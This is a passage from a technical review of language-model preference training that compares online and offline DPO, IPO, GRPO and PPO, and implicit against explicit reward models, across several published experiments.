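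### What a comparison of whole pipelines cannot separate

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, the comparison between RLOO and DPO on the 8B model depended on the source of reward. RLOO was 7 points ahead with one source and 13 points behind with the other, although neither algorithm had changed. An experimenter who used only the first source could have confidently reported that RLOO was better, and one who used only the second could have reported the opposite.

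*DDO-RM* (2026), which introduces another method based on a reward model, states that a fair test of such methods requires the same reward model, the same prompts and a matched budget for generating responses. DPO can meet the first condition only if the reward model labels its preference pairs. Bhaskar and colleagues nearly met all three conditions. Their DPO runs used about 60,500 responses, eight for each of 7,560 prompts, and their GRPO runs generated about 61,400.

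Even in that comparison, several differences remain, and any of them could explain GRPO's lead. DPO trained only on responses from the starting model, while GRPO trained on responses from the current policy. GRPO used the scores of all eight responses to a prompt, whereas the DPO loss uses only which of two responses is better. The penalties for leaving the reference policy also differed, with β = 0.1 for DPO and a KL coefficient of 0.001 for GRPO.

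Comparisons of DPO and PPO also depend on how well each method was tuned. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) spent about 86,000 GPU hours varying the settings of DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO. They used the datasets from Xu and colleagues but a newer model, Phi-3 Medium. At their best settings, the three methods scored almost the same. DPO's quality fell sharply between its best run and the run at the 75th percentile, and many of its runs learned nothing beyond the SFT model. An experimenter who tries only a few settings may well get one of these weaker runs and blame the method. The study did not include PPO, but the sentiment experiment in the original DPO paper suggests that PPO can also be sensitive to its settings.

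Testing whether fresh responses explain GRPO's lead would require training with the DPO loss on responses from the current policy, using the same reward model and a comparable search over settings. If the gap closed, the age of the data would be the likely cause; otherwise, the loss and the penalty would be the next things to examine.

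## Experiments on why online training does better

Two research groups have compared training on fresh responses with training on a fixed dataset while keeping the loss the same. One group used the IPO loss and the other used the DPO loss, and in both cases training on fresh responses did better. The choice between a pairwise loss and a policy gradient therefore can't be the whole reason for full RLHF's lead.

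The result is puzzling because both arms of each experiment started from the same information. A model trained on the fixed dataset labelled the fresh responses, so they added no new human judgements. Researchers have suggested that fresh responses cover a wider range of possible outputs, that training on the policy's current outputs helps, or that a separate reward model learns more from the judgements than the policy can. Each explanation fits some of the experiments but not others.

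### The gap with the loss held fixed

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) simulated the human judges to measure true quality. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons, relabelled the training pairs with it, and used it as the final judge. Most of the policies had 770 million parameters.

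In the offline runs, the policy was trained on the relabelled pairs with the IPO loss. In the online runs, a second, smaller preference model, also with 770 million parameters, was first trained on the same pairs. The policy then generated two responses to each prompt, this preference model labelled the preferred one, and the policy was trained on the resulting pairs with the IPO loss. Tang and colleagues ran this comparison on four datasets: summaries of Reddit posts, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, and conversations from Chatbot Arena.

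Tang and colleagues treated the KL divergence from the SFT policy as a budget and plotted the win rate against it. Comparing runs after the same number of steps could mislead, because some move the policy much further from its starting point than others. In every case the win rate rose and then fell, the usual sign of over-optimisation. The online runs generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and their peaks were higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness.

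Poor tuning is unlikely to explain why offline training did worse, since the offline runs covered three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, whereas the online runs used a single setting. However, the comparison does not account for the extra compute that online training uses. Online training also used a more flexible preference model, which took both responses as input together, while a policy trained with the IPO loss has to score each response separately.

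### Coverage, quality and order

Online training may do better because it uses a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run (4,000 batches of 32) as an offline dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the starting policy, data and loss are identical. Shuffling the pairs keeps the same prompts, responses and labels, but each batch no longer matches what the policy is generating at that point in training.

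The shuffled pairs did little better than the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where they closed much of the gap. Heavier shuffling lowered performance, but a small amount did not, so the responses can be slightly out of date.

This is good evidence against the idea that online training does better because its collection of responses has better coverage. It is weaker evidence against the coverage theorems, in which DPO goes wrong when the policy drifts towards responses missing from the data. The saved pairs show only where one online run drifted. A new run on the shuffled pairs may drift somewhere else, and nothing in the collection would then correct it, whereas an online run keeps getting labels for whatever it has started to write. Reinforcement learning researchers have seen something similar, which they call the tandem effect, when one agent learns passively from another's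 experience.

Tang and colleagues tested whether offline training did worse because the responses in its data were not good enough. They sampled new pairs from the final policy of an online run, which wrote much better responses than the SFT model, and had the 11-billion-parameter judge label them directly. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model, even after 20,000 steps.

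Existing theory predicts a better result, because the ideal IPO policy should improve on whichever policy generated the data. The theory assumes that the policy generating the data could have written any response, but in practice a strong policy writes a narrow range. Comparing two excellent responses also gives the SFT model no information about how either compares with what it writes now.

Offline training seems to work best on data near the policy's starting point, which is also where an online run begins. Two further datasets each paired responses from a weaker policy with responses from a stronger one. The first used the SFT model and step 800 of an online run, and the second used steps 800 and 4,000. The policy learned more from the first, which included the SFT model's responses. The original dataset was also hard to beat. Its responses were close to what the SFT model would write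 anyway, because the model had trained on both responses in every pair.

### Better classifiers, worse writers

A DPO or IPO policy can act as a classifier, because its implicit rewards rank any two responses. Tang and colleagues asked whether offline policies generate worse responses because they classify less accurately than a separate preference model.

The offline policies were worse classifiers than the preference model. The preference model agreed with the large judge on about 70% to 90% of its training pairs, depending on the dataset, while the offline policies peaked at around 70%. The preference model was also more accurate on responses from the online runs, although its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. That decline may partly explain why the online runs eventually over-optimised.

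But a policy's own accuracy at classifying preference pairs is a poor predictor of how well it writes. Offline policies classified 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed below about 50%, no better than guessing, and still wrote better responses. Accuracy and win rate were also hardly correlated within the offline runs.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to the online policy's changing training data. Whenever the policy starts to separate good responses from bad ones in the latest batch, it also starts writing different responses, so it trains little on any fixed set of pairs. Offline training improves classification of a fixed set, but in these experiments it did so partly by making the winning responses less likely and the losing ones even less likely. None of the policies, online or offline, could rank pairs of their own responses significantly better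 than chance. An optimal policy could, so all of them were probably far from optimal.

These results suggest that training an offline policy to classify existing preference pairs more accurately won't improve the responses it generates. The accuracy of the separate preference model may still matter, since that model supplied every label in the online runs.

### A different loss and larger policies

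The gap between online and offline training might also come from using a loss that contrasts two responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues tried a loss that drops the losing response and trains the policy to imitate the winner. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets they report. On the third, Chatbot Arena, offline training did about as well or slightly better.

With this loss, however, the shuffled online data worked as well as online training. Coverage may thus explain most of the gap when the policy only imitates. The difference may arise because the IPO loss also lowers the probability of losing responses. If the policy would never write those responses, lowering their probability does little good and may shift probability somewhere unhelpful.

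Larger policies, with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, reached higher peaks. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed only slowly as the policies grew. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled data narrowed faster on two of the three tasks, so the order of the data may matter less for bigger models. Tang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gap would eventually close. All their models belonged to T5, an older family, so it is risky to extrapolate to the much larger policies that companies train now.

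### The same question with the DPO loss

Swamy and colleagues accept that the gap exists but doubt that on-policy sampling explains it. Processing a dataset can't add information to it, a result known in information theory as the data-processing inequality. A reward model fitted to the human judgements therefore can't contain more information about people's preferences than the judgements do, and neither can new responses labelled by that model. Someone with unlimited computing power could even work out the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling.

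The argument concerns what the data contain, but a real network gets only a few thousand updates and may well learn more from some responses than from others, even if they are all redundant in this sense. Still, it is fair to ask advocates of on-policy sampling to explain how it helps.

Their main experiment trained open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons. This approximates the condition in their equivalence theorem that the policy and reward classes match.

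For the online arm, the starting policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model ranked them. The top and bottom summaries formed a pair for the DPO loss, with the same settings and number of updates as in the offline arm. The policy generated all the summaries before training, so this was a single round of iterative DPO rather than a continuous loop.

GPT-4o compared the summaries on 600 posts and preferred those from the online policy. Swamy and colleagues also started from the policy that offline DPO had already trained, and a round of online DPO improved it more than a second pass through the original pairs did. To check that the online policies weren't just exploiting quirks in GPT-4o's judging, they also calculated how well each policy fitted the human data, with a penalty for diverging from the reference policy. The online policies did better on this measure too.

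### What Swamy and colleagues ruled out

One explanation is that offline methods fail to keep the policy near the reference, as the coverage theorems suggest. Swamy and colleagues reply that HyPO, which adds a proper KL penalty to DPO, still falls short of online training, and that SimPO does well on several benchmarks with no reference policy at all. The online and offline arms of their experiment also used the same regulariser. The shared regulariser is weaker evidence than it seems, because the DPO loss involves probabilities only for responses in its data. In the online arm those responses came from the starting policy, so the same formula may have restrained the policy more effectively there.

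Redundant data might also make the optimum easier to find, much as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the puzzle already has only one solution. If so, more redundant data should help more. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts from the SFT data, with fresh summaries labelled by the reward model. The win rate hardly changed, which counts against the idea, although the original set may already have been large enough for any benefit to level off.

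Swamy and colleagues then tested whether reward models help because they make better use of varied data. The human comparisons involved summaries from many different policies, so the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the SFT policy wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the better one. On this dataset, online DPO from the SFT policy did only about as well as offline DPO. But a further round of online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy, still produced an improvement, so better use of varied data can't be the only reason reward models help.

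Finally, reward models may generalise better than policies to unfamiliar responses. The usual comparison between a standard reward model and DPO's implicit reward changes two things at once, because the implicit reward sums token log probabilities and subtracts those of the reference policy. To separate these differences, Swamy and colleagues trained a third kind of model, whose reward was the policy's log probability without the subtraction.

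The ordinary reward model predicted held-out human judgements best, followed by the model without a reference and then DPO's implicit reward. The models ranked in the same order when each was used to pick the best of several summaries, provided there were enough summaries to choose from. Better predictions on familiar data therefore went along with better choices among new responses. This doesn't explain why the three models differed on familiar data, given that they started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same pairs.

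### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation that builds on the earlier argument that a reward is often a simpler function than the optimal policy, just as checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Neural networks, even large ones, often learn simple functions from fewer examples. Fitting a reward model would then find a simple reward first, and the reinforcement learning stage would have to consider only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline DPO searches through all policies.

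This would save data because, in standard bounds, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Suppose there are a million possible policies, but only a thousand are optimal for some simple reward. Searching only the thousand would take about half as many examples. Swamy and colleagues prove that a direct method confined to those policies would reach the same result as full RLHF, if the networks can represent the relevant functions. However, the only known practical way to impose that restriction is to fit a reward model first.

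The summarisation experiments gave some evidence that judging summaries is simple. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was not clearly better.

They then tried to remove the difference in difficulty between judging and writing, which should make the advantage of online training disappear. First they made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. Online DPO improved on the offline policy by at most about one percentage point. Then they made judging about as hard as writing by replacing the judge with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score described earlier. Online DPO brought no improvement, but a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

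The ROUGE-L result may also have occurred because the reward model predicts this score badly. If so, a round of training on its labels would not help, regardless of whether judging is easier than writing. The experiment would be more convincing if it used a reward that is hard to learn and showed that the reward model had learned it.

Varying the amount of data is a weaker test of the theory. With unlimited comparisons the gap should vanish, since the data would determine the policy completely. When Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the summarisation data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points of win rate. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to start closing. That may be true, but then a constant gap isn't much support for the theory.

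### Why a policy makes a poorer judge

Other experiments compare implicit and explicit rewards directly. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on one of three datasets and tested them on that dataset and five others. They used Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B.

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons, and the average accuracies across the nine combinations of model and training data differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons, by about 3 points on average, and the largest difference was 7 points. Changing only the prompts (from Reddit posts to news articles) or only the source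 of the responses gave similar results.

The first of these findings seems to contradict Swamy and colleagues, who found that explicit reward models did better even on familiar data. The results may differ partly because the two groups measured different things. Lin and colleagues counted how often a model ranked a pair correctly, while Swamy and colleagues measured how much probability it gave to the recorded judgement. An implicit reward could rank pairs well but score worse on the second measure because it was over- or underconfident.

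Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer a mechanism. An explicit reward model summarises the prompt and response in a vector $h$, the network's hidden representation, and calculates the reward from that vector with one linear layer. If training changes only this last layer, a step on one preference pair changes the reward of another response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ by

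$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight that shrinks as the model ranks the pair more confidently. The reward rises if the new response's representation resembles the chosen response's more than the rejected one's. These representations largely reflect meaning, so the new response can benefit even if it shares no words with the chosen one.

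An implicit reward depends on the exact tokens in a response. Suppose "Yes" is the chosen response, "No" is the rejected one, and each is a single token. If training changes only the model's output layer, a DPO step raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No". It doesn't change the relative probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope", so the model learns nothing about which is better. Razin and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an implicit reward model is never better than chance on tokens missing from the training data. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representations are good enough.

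Longer responses can make this problem worse. The probabilities of all possible tokens at a given position sum to one, so making the chosen wording more likely can make other suitable wordings less likely. A paraphrase of a good response may then receive a lower reward.

An experiment with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters showed an extreme case of this. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and always marked the agreeing ones as chosen. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new prompts. When paraphrases replaced the original responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. This is far below chance, so training had reversed their ranking of the paraphrases. The training data contained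 only eight different responses, which strongly encouraged the models to memorise wording, so the effect should be much milder with real datasets.

Razin and colleagues also trained six models with up to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The explicit models were usually more accurate on new responses from the same dataset and on paraphrases or translations of them. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. This fits the theory, because the shift to mathematics and code is not mainly a change in wording.

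It fits less well with the results of Lin and colleagues, who found that explicit models did better on nearly every other dataset. But their own results on reasoning problems are mixed. When Gemma-2B was trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit model was 11 points more accurate, but when it was trained on Chatbot Arena, the implicit model was almost 12 points more accurate. A mechanism and experiments now support the claim that implicit rewards are weak on new wording, but there is no comparably firm result for new subjects.

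Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that an implicit reward is worse because the model has to learn to write good responses as well as judge them. They used Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a graph that visit every point exactly once. Such a route is easy to check but computationally hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter implicit reward model could not write a single correct route, yet it told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new graphs, against 98.0% for an explicit reward model.

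This is because an implicit reward measures a change in probability. It can be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones by a margin δ even if the policy makes correct answers no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference does. With a margin of 0.5 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of 148. If the reference wrote a correct route one time in a billion, the trained policy would still need almost seven million attempts on average to write one.

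This result counts against the theory of Swamy and colleagues, which implies that the explicit model should have a clear advantage on a task where judging is so much easier than writing. It doesn't refute the theory, because their main claim is about how well the final policy writes with limited data, and Razin and colleagues did not train any policies online. But it suggests that implicit rewards are inaccurate more because they are sensitive to wording than because writing is difficult.

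### Passing the reward model's judgements to an offline policy

If a separate reward model is what makes online training better, an offline policy should also benefit from one. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) tested this on short dialogues from HH-RLHF. It used a reward model based on Mistral-7B in place of human judges, and Pythia models with 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters as the policies.

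The first experiment compared an explicit preference model with DPO's implicit one. The explicit model came closer to the true preference probabilities and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses. The second finding is safer because the printed formula for the implicit model's probabilities leaves out β. With β = 0.05, this would make the model's margins 20 times too large, but it wouldn't change which responses the model picks as best and worst.

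Another test used random labels. The implicit reward model could memorise them completely, while the explicit one remained at chance. Both had the same underlying network, but an implicit reward uses the whole output layer for every token, whereas an explicit one reduces the response to a single vector and then to a number. The two classes of functions may therefore match less closely in practice than the equivalence theorem assumes.

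Their method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation), first fits an explicit preference model to the offline data. It then uses that model's estimate $\hat p$ of the chance that people prefer the chosen response to soften the labels in the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[t\log p_\theta + (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)\big], \qquad t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

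Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to the same preference, and α sets the weight of the recorded preference. With α = 1 this is ordinary DPO. If α = 0.5 and the preference model gives the chosen response a 60% chance of being preferred, the target is 0.8. The policy reaches this target at a finite margin between the implicit rewards, so a single recorded preference no longer drives it to an extreme.

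| Method, Pythia-2.8B | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DPO with fixed smoothing of labels, two versions | 54.7% and 58.3% | 0.91 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, after three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but it closes only about half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. It takes two thirds longer than DPO and 42% less time than iterative DPO. Softening every label by the same amount made DPO worse, so softer labels alone do not explain the gain. Results were also worse when an implicit reward model supplied the probabilities instead of an explicit one.

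Iterative DPO is harder to assess in this experiment because each of its three rounds used a different third of the prompts. Its win rate was 41.2% after the first round and 61.8% after the second, so it overtook ordinary DPO only in the last round, when it had seen all the prompts. Fresh responses labelled by an explicit model evidently did not make up for having far fewer prompts and updates.

Zhang and colleagues also reversed some of the preference labels at random. With 30% reversed, the win rates were 59.6% for DP3O, 54.4% for iterative DPO and 49.1% for DPO. With 45% reversed, DP3O and DPO still reached 39.9% and 37.6%, but iterative DPO fell to 11.3%. It got worse with every round and ended up well below the SFT model. An inaccurate preference model does more damage in iterative training because each round trains the policy further on the preference model's mistakes.

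On larger models, the improvement over DPO was small. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6% with DP3O and 15.1% with DPO for Mistral-7B, and 19.3% and 18.2% for Llama-3-8B. The DPO figures came from earlier experiments by Meng and colleagues, and changing the random seed can produce differences of this size, so the controlled experiments are better evidence for the method.

### Where the explanations conflict

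The shuffled data is the clearest evidence against the coverage explanation. With the IPO loss, the online run's own pairs usually didn't work when shuffled, though they should have worked in any order if the range of responses were what mattered. Coverage does explain the result for two-word summaries, perhaps as well as Swamy and colleagues' theory does. There are far fewer possible summaries of two words than of fifty, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them and the policy has fewer responses outside the data to drift towards.

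On-policy sampling explains why order matters and why excellent responses from a much stronger policy help the SFT model so little. It also explains why the first round of online DPO lost its advantage when the SFT policy generated the responses for both arms, even though only the online arm used a separate reward model, a result that Swamy and colleagues mention only briefly. But on-policy sampling alone doesn't explain why fresh responses stop helping when ROUGE-L is the reward, or why the kind of reward model that labels the responses matters.

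The separate reward model explains that difference and why DP3O improved without any fresh responses. It doesn't easily explain the shuffled-data result, because the policy learned little from those pairs even though the same preference model had labelled them and the online run. Swamy and colleagues' version of this explanation also predicts a consistent gap between online and offline training, whatever the source of the responses. Their test with SFT-written pairs doesn't support that prediction for the first round.

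The evidence better supports the view that both the source of the responses and the source of the labels matter. Lin and colleagues ran iterative DPO on Gemma-2B twice, once with labels from the DPO policy's implicit reward and once with labels from an explicit reward model. The table shows their length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, along with average win rates from a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The two sets of win rates are on different scales.

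| Responses | Source of the labels | Lin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Original judgements | 10.1% | 63.3% |
| Fixed | Original judgements softened by an explicit model | Not tested | 68.0% |
| Fresh | Implicit reward | 11.1% | Not tested |
| Fresh | Explicit reward model | 13.9% | 72.7% |

In the first experiment, fresh responses with implicit labels added 1.0 points, and switching to an explicit reward model added another 2.7. In the second, the explicit model added 4.7 points on fixed responses, and switching to fresh responses added another 4.7. Lin and colleagues' iterative rounds also used new prompts, which may have contributed to both their gains. Neither group tested all four combinations of fixed or fresh responses with an implicit or explicit reward model, so it is unclear how far the benefits of fresh responses and a separate reward model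 overlap.

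## Experiments with fresh data: can the simpler methods use it as well?

If much of full RLHF's lead comes from fresh responses and a separate labeller, a direct method that gets both should catch up. It does in the most complete test so far. Most of the experiments that seem to contradict this have a weak labeller, a small effect or an unclear measure.

### What each method can do with new data

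New data may be prompts, responses or human judgements. Full RLHF can use prompts without responses immediately, but new human judgements take longer to affect the policy because developers must refit the reward model and then repeat the reinforcement learning stage. Offline DPO can train directly on a newly judged pair, but it cannot use a new prompt until someone has collected two responses to it and compared them.

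However, a model can do the comparing. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) fitted a small scoring model to 30% of the human judgements in a dataset and used it to label the remaining pairs. They then trained a larger model on those labels with a DPO loss that weighted each pair by $2\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 1$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the small model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses. Pairs with similar scores therefore had little weight.

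With a 0.5-billion-parameter labeller and a 7-billion-parameter policy, both from the Qwen2.5 family, the trained policy outscored its SFT version on 70.6% of prompts, according to a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO on all the human judgements reached 65.1%. The small model agreed with the human judges only about 65% of the time, and labels from a small model without the weighting worked roughly as well as human ones, so the weighting probably explains most of the gain. Offline DPO can therefore learn from pairs that no person has judged, although the responses in those pairs are still old.

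### The online loop

Guo and colleagues' *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024) describes a fully online version of DPO that starts from prompts alone. The current policy generates two responses to a prompt, a reward model or an AI judge picks the better one, and a gradient step on the DPO loss for that pair updates the policy. The updated policy then responds to the next prompt. In practice, each step handles a batch of prompts.

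Like full RLHF, this loop can use any prompt. It also needs generation and a separate labeller, both of which DPO was meant to avoid. According to *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025), the early experiments closed much, but not all, of the gap with PPO.

In the safety experiment by Xu, Fu and colleagues described earlier, training DPO on fresh responses closed only part of its gap with PPO. Over four rounds of iterative DPO, the share of safe responses rose from 86.7% to 99.9%, which matched PPO's 99.5%. But the helpfulness score stayed near −3, compared with +1.69 for PPO.

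### How fresh do the responses have to be?

Lanchantin and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO. They used the training loop introduced earlier, which replaces the model that generates responses with the current one every $s$ updates. In the offline runs, the starting model generated the responses, so the data was on-policy at first and became less so as training continued. They ran GRPO only with fully fresh responses, because its correction for stale responses has not been proven valid when the advantage applies to a whole response.

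For mathematics, a program checked the final answers to problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, averaged over 50 attempts per problem.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, renewed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
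| DPO, renewed every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO improved about half as much as online DPO. The four methods with renewed responses ended within two points of one another on MATH500 and within one point on NuminaMath, differences about as large as chance would produce given the standard errors. On AMC23 the standard errors are around 5 points, so the differences there mean little. Each update used 64 problems, so at $s=100$ a single copy of the model answered 6,400 problems before it was replaced, and this did not appear to reduce accuracy.

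For open-ended tasks, the researchers used 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scores from a reward model called Athene-RM-8B. Training was too unstable here when they renewed the responses every 100 updates, so they tried intervals of 5 and 10. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

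| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, renewed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, renewed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

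Online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points. It beat GRPO in three of the four comparisons, but GRPO was 4 points ahead on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, so neither has a consistent lead.

These scores probably overstate how much the models improved. The reward model tends to give long answers higher scores, and responses got longer during the online runs. Lanchantin and colleagues compensated by choosing the saved version of each model with the highest length-adjusted reward. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with online DPO scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 43.5 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family. On Arena-Hard, the larger model scored higher, at 56.4 to 50.4.

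In the mathematics runs, online and semi-online DPO updated the reference policy whenever they renewed the responses, while offline DPO kept its original reference. Any gain over offline DPO in those runs could therefore come from the fresh responses, the updated reference or both. In the chat runs, every method kept a fixed reference, so the large gain there must come from the fresh responses.

### Does it matter that DPO uses only two responses?

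GRPO scored about 5 points higher than offline DPO in the comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues, but that comparison did not show whether the gap came from the age of the data or from the loss. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that it came from the age of the data, at least for their model and reward models. They also tested the loss more directly.

For mathematics, a variant of DPO used the whole group of responses, as GRPO does, by pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one and averaging the losses. Neither this change nor adding the GRPO loss as well made a substantial difference. Larger groups did not help GRPO much either. Its MATH500 score was 55.7% with 4 responses per problem, 58.1% with 8 and 57.6% with 12.

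Problems that are too easy or too hard give DPO no pair to train on, and roughly half of the NuminaMath problems in each batch dropped out of DPO training for this reason. Such problems are no use to GRPO either, because its advantages on them are all zero.

### Training on both kinds of task

One attraction of full RLHF is that it can combine rewards from different sources. Online DPO can do this too, since a program can label the mathematics pairs and a reward model can label the chat pairs in the same batch. The next table gives Lanchantin and colleagues' results for online DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge for the chat benchmarks.

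| Training data | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the model's MATH500 score by 12 points, and training on chat after mathematics erased all the gains from the mathematics training. Mixing the two preserved nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and slightly raised the chat scores. Fresh data evidently improves what its labeller measures and can make the model worse at other tasks, much as PPO and GRPO did in the earlier comparisons.

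The higher chat scores in the last three rows are harder to interpret. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that checkable problems help because chat benchmarks contain some mathematics and coding. But the chat-only run used 1,000 WildChat prompts, while the mixed run used 50,000 and the run that ended with chat used 100,000. More unlabelled prompts might have produced some of the same gains without any mathematics. The experiments also used only one starting model.

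### A labeller that fails on new responses

Afzali and colleagues also tried their small labeller in an online loop with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy, and here it did badly. The table shows the share of prompts on which the trained model outscored its SFT version, so a figure below 50% means training made the model worse.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, human judgements | 66.0% | 55.0% |
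| Offline weighted DPO, small labeller | 73.3% | 62.7% |
| Online weighted DPO, small labeller | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Online DPO, dedicated reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |

The offline figures come from the paper's main results for this model. A comparison in the appendix gives 61.3% and 56.6% for offline training with the small labeller, but elsewhere the paper reports those figures for a 13-billion-parameter OPT model. Offline training beats online training with the small labeller on either set of figures.

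Online DPO with a dedicated reward model scored highest, so this result is not evidence for offline training in general. That reward model also had only half a billion parameters, so size was not the problem. Afzali and colleagues attribute the problem to a change in the data, because their labeller was trained on a fraction of an old dataset whose responses looked quite different from the policy's. However, the dedicated reward model also scored new responses, and evidently did so well enough. Zhang, Zhou and Cai's experiment with reversed labels fits the same pattern, since iterative DPO got worse with every round.

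### Online DPO without a gain

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), a study of preference training in several European languages, reports a case that is harder to explain. For the offline runs, EuroLLM-9B generated 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The chosen response was the one with the highest score, and the rejected response was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the mean. Earlier work had found that this worked better than rejecting the lowest-scoring response.

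They then compared offline DPO with an online version that generated 16 responses per prompt during training and used the same reward model. On Danish language tasks, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept that gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and fluctuated more.

Zhang and colleagues argue that online training with an external reward model creates a feedback loop in which the policy amplifies the reward model's biases. That can happen, but Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model for chat, and online DPO still improved performance a great deal. The reward model in the Danish experiment was trained on English preference data, which may have made it less reliable as the policy changed. The smaller number of responses may also have mattered.

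The measure also leaves little room for a difference to appear. Its tasks test skills such as reading comprehension and knowledge, and even the successful offline run changed the score by less than a point. Zhang and colleagues call the result "suggestive", since it covers one language and one online method.

Both arms also trained on the model's own responses, so the result doesn't support using other models' responses. Zhang and colleagues agree with Tajwar and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that a model's own mediocre responses make better preference data than responses from elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues trained EuroLLM-9B on responses from aya-3B, a smaller model, the average gain over seven languages fell from about 0.4 points to 0.2. The drop fits Tajwar and colleagues' conclusion, but it is tiny, and aya-3B is also a weaker model, so the responses may have differed in quality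 as well as origin.

### Is online DPO just imitation?

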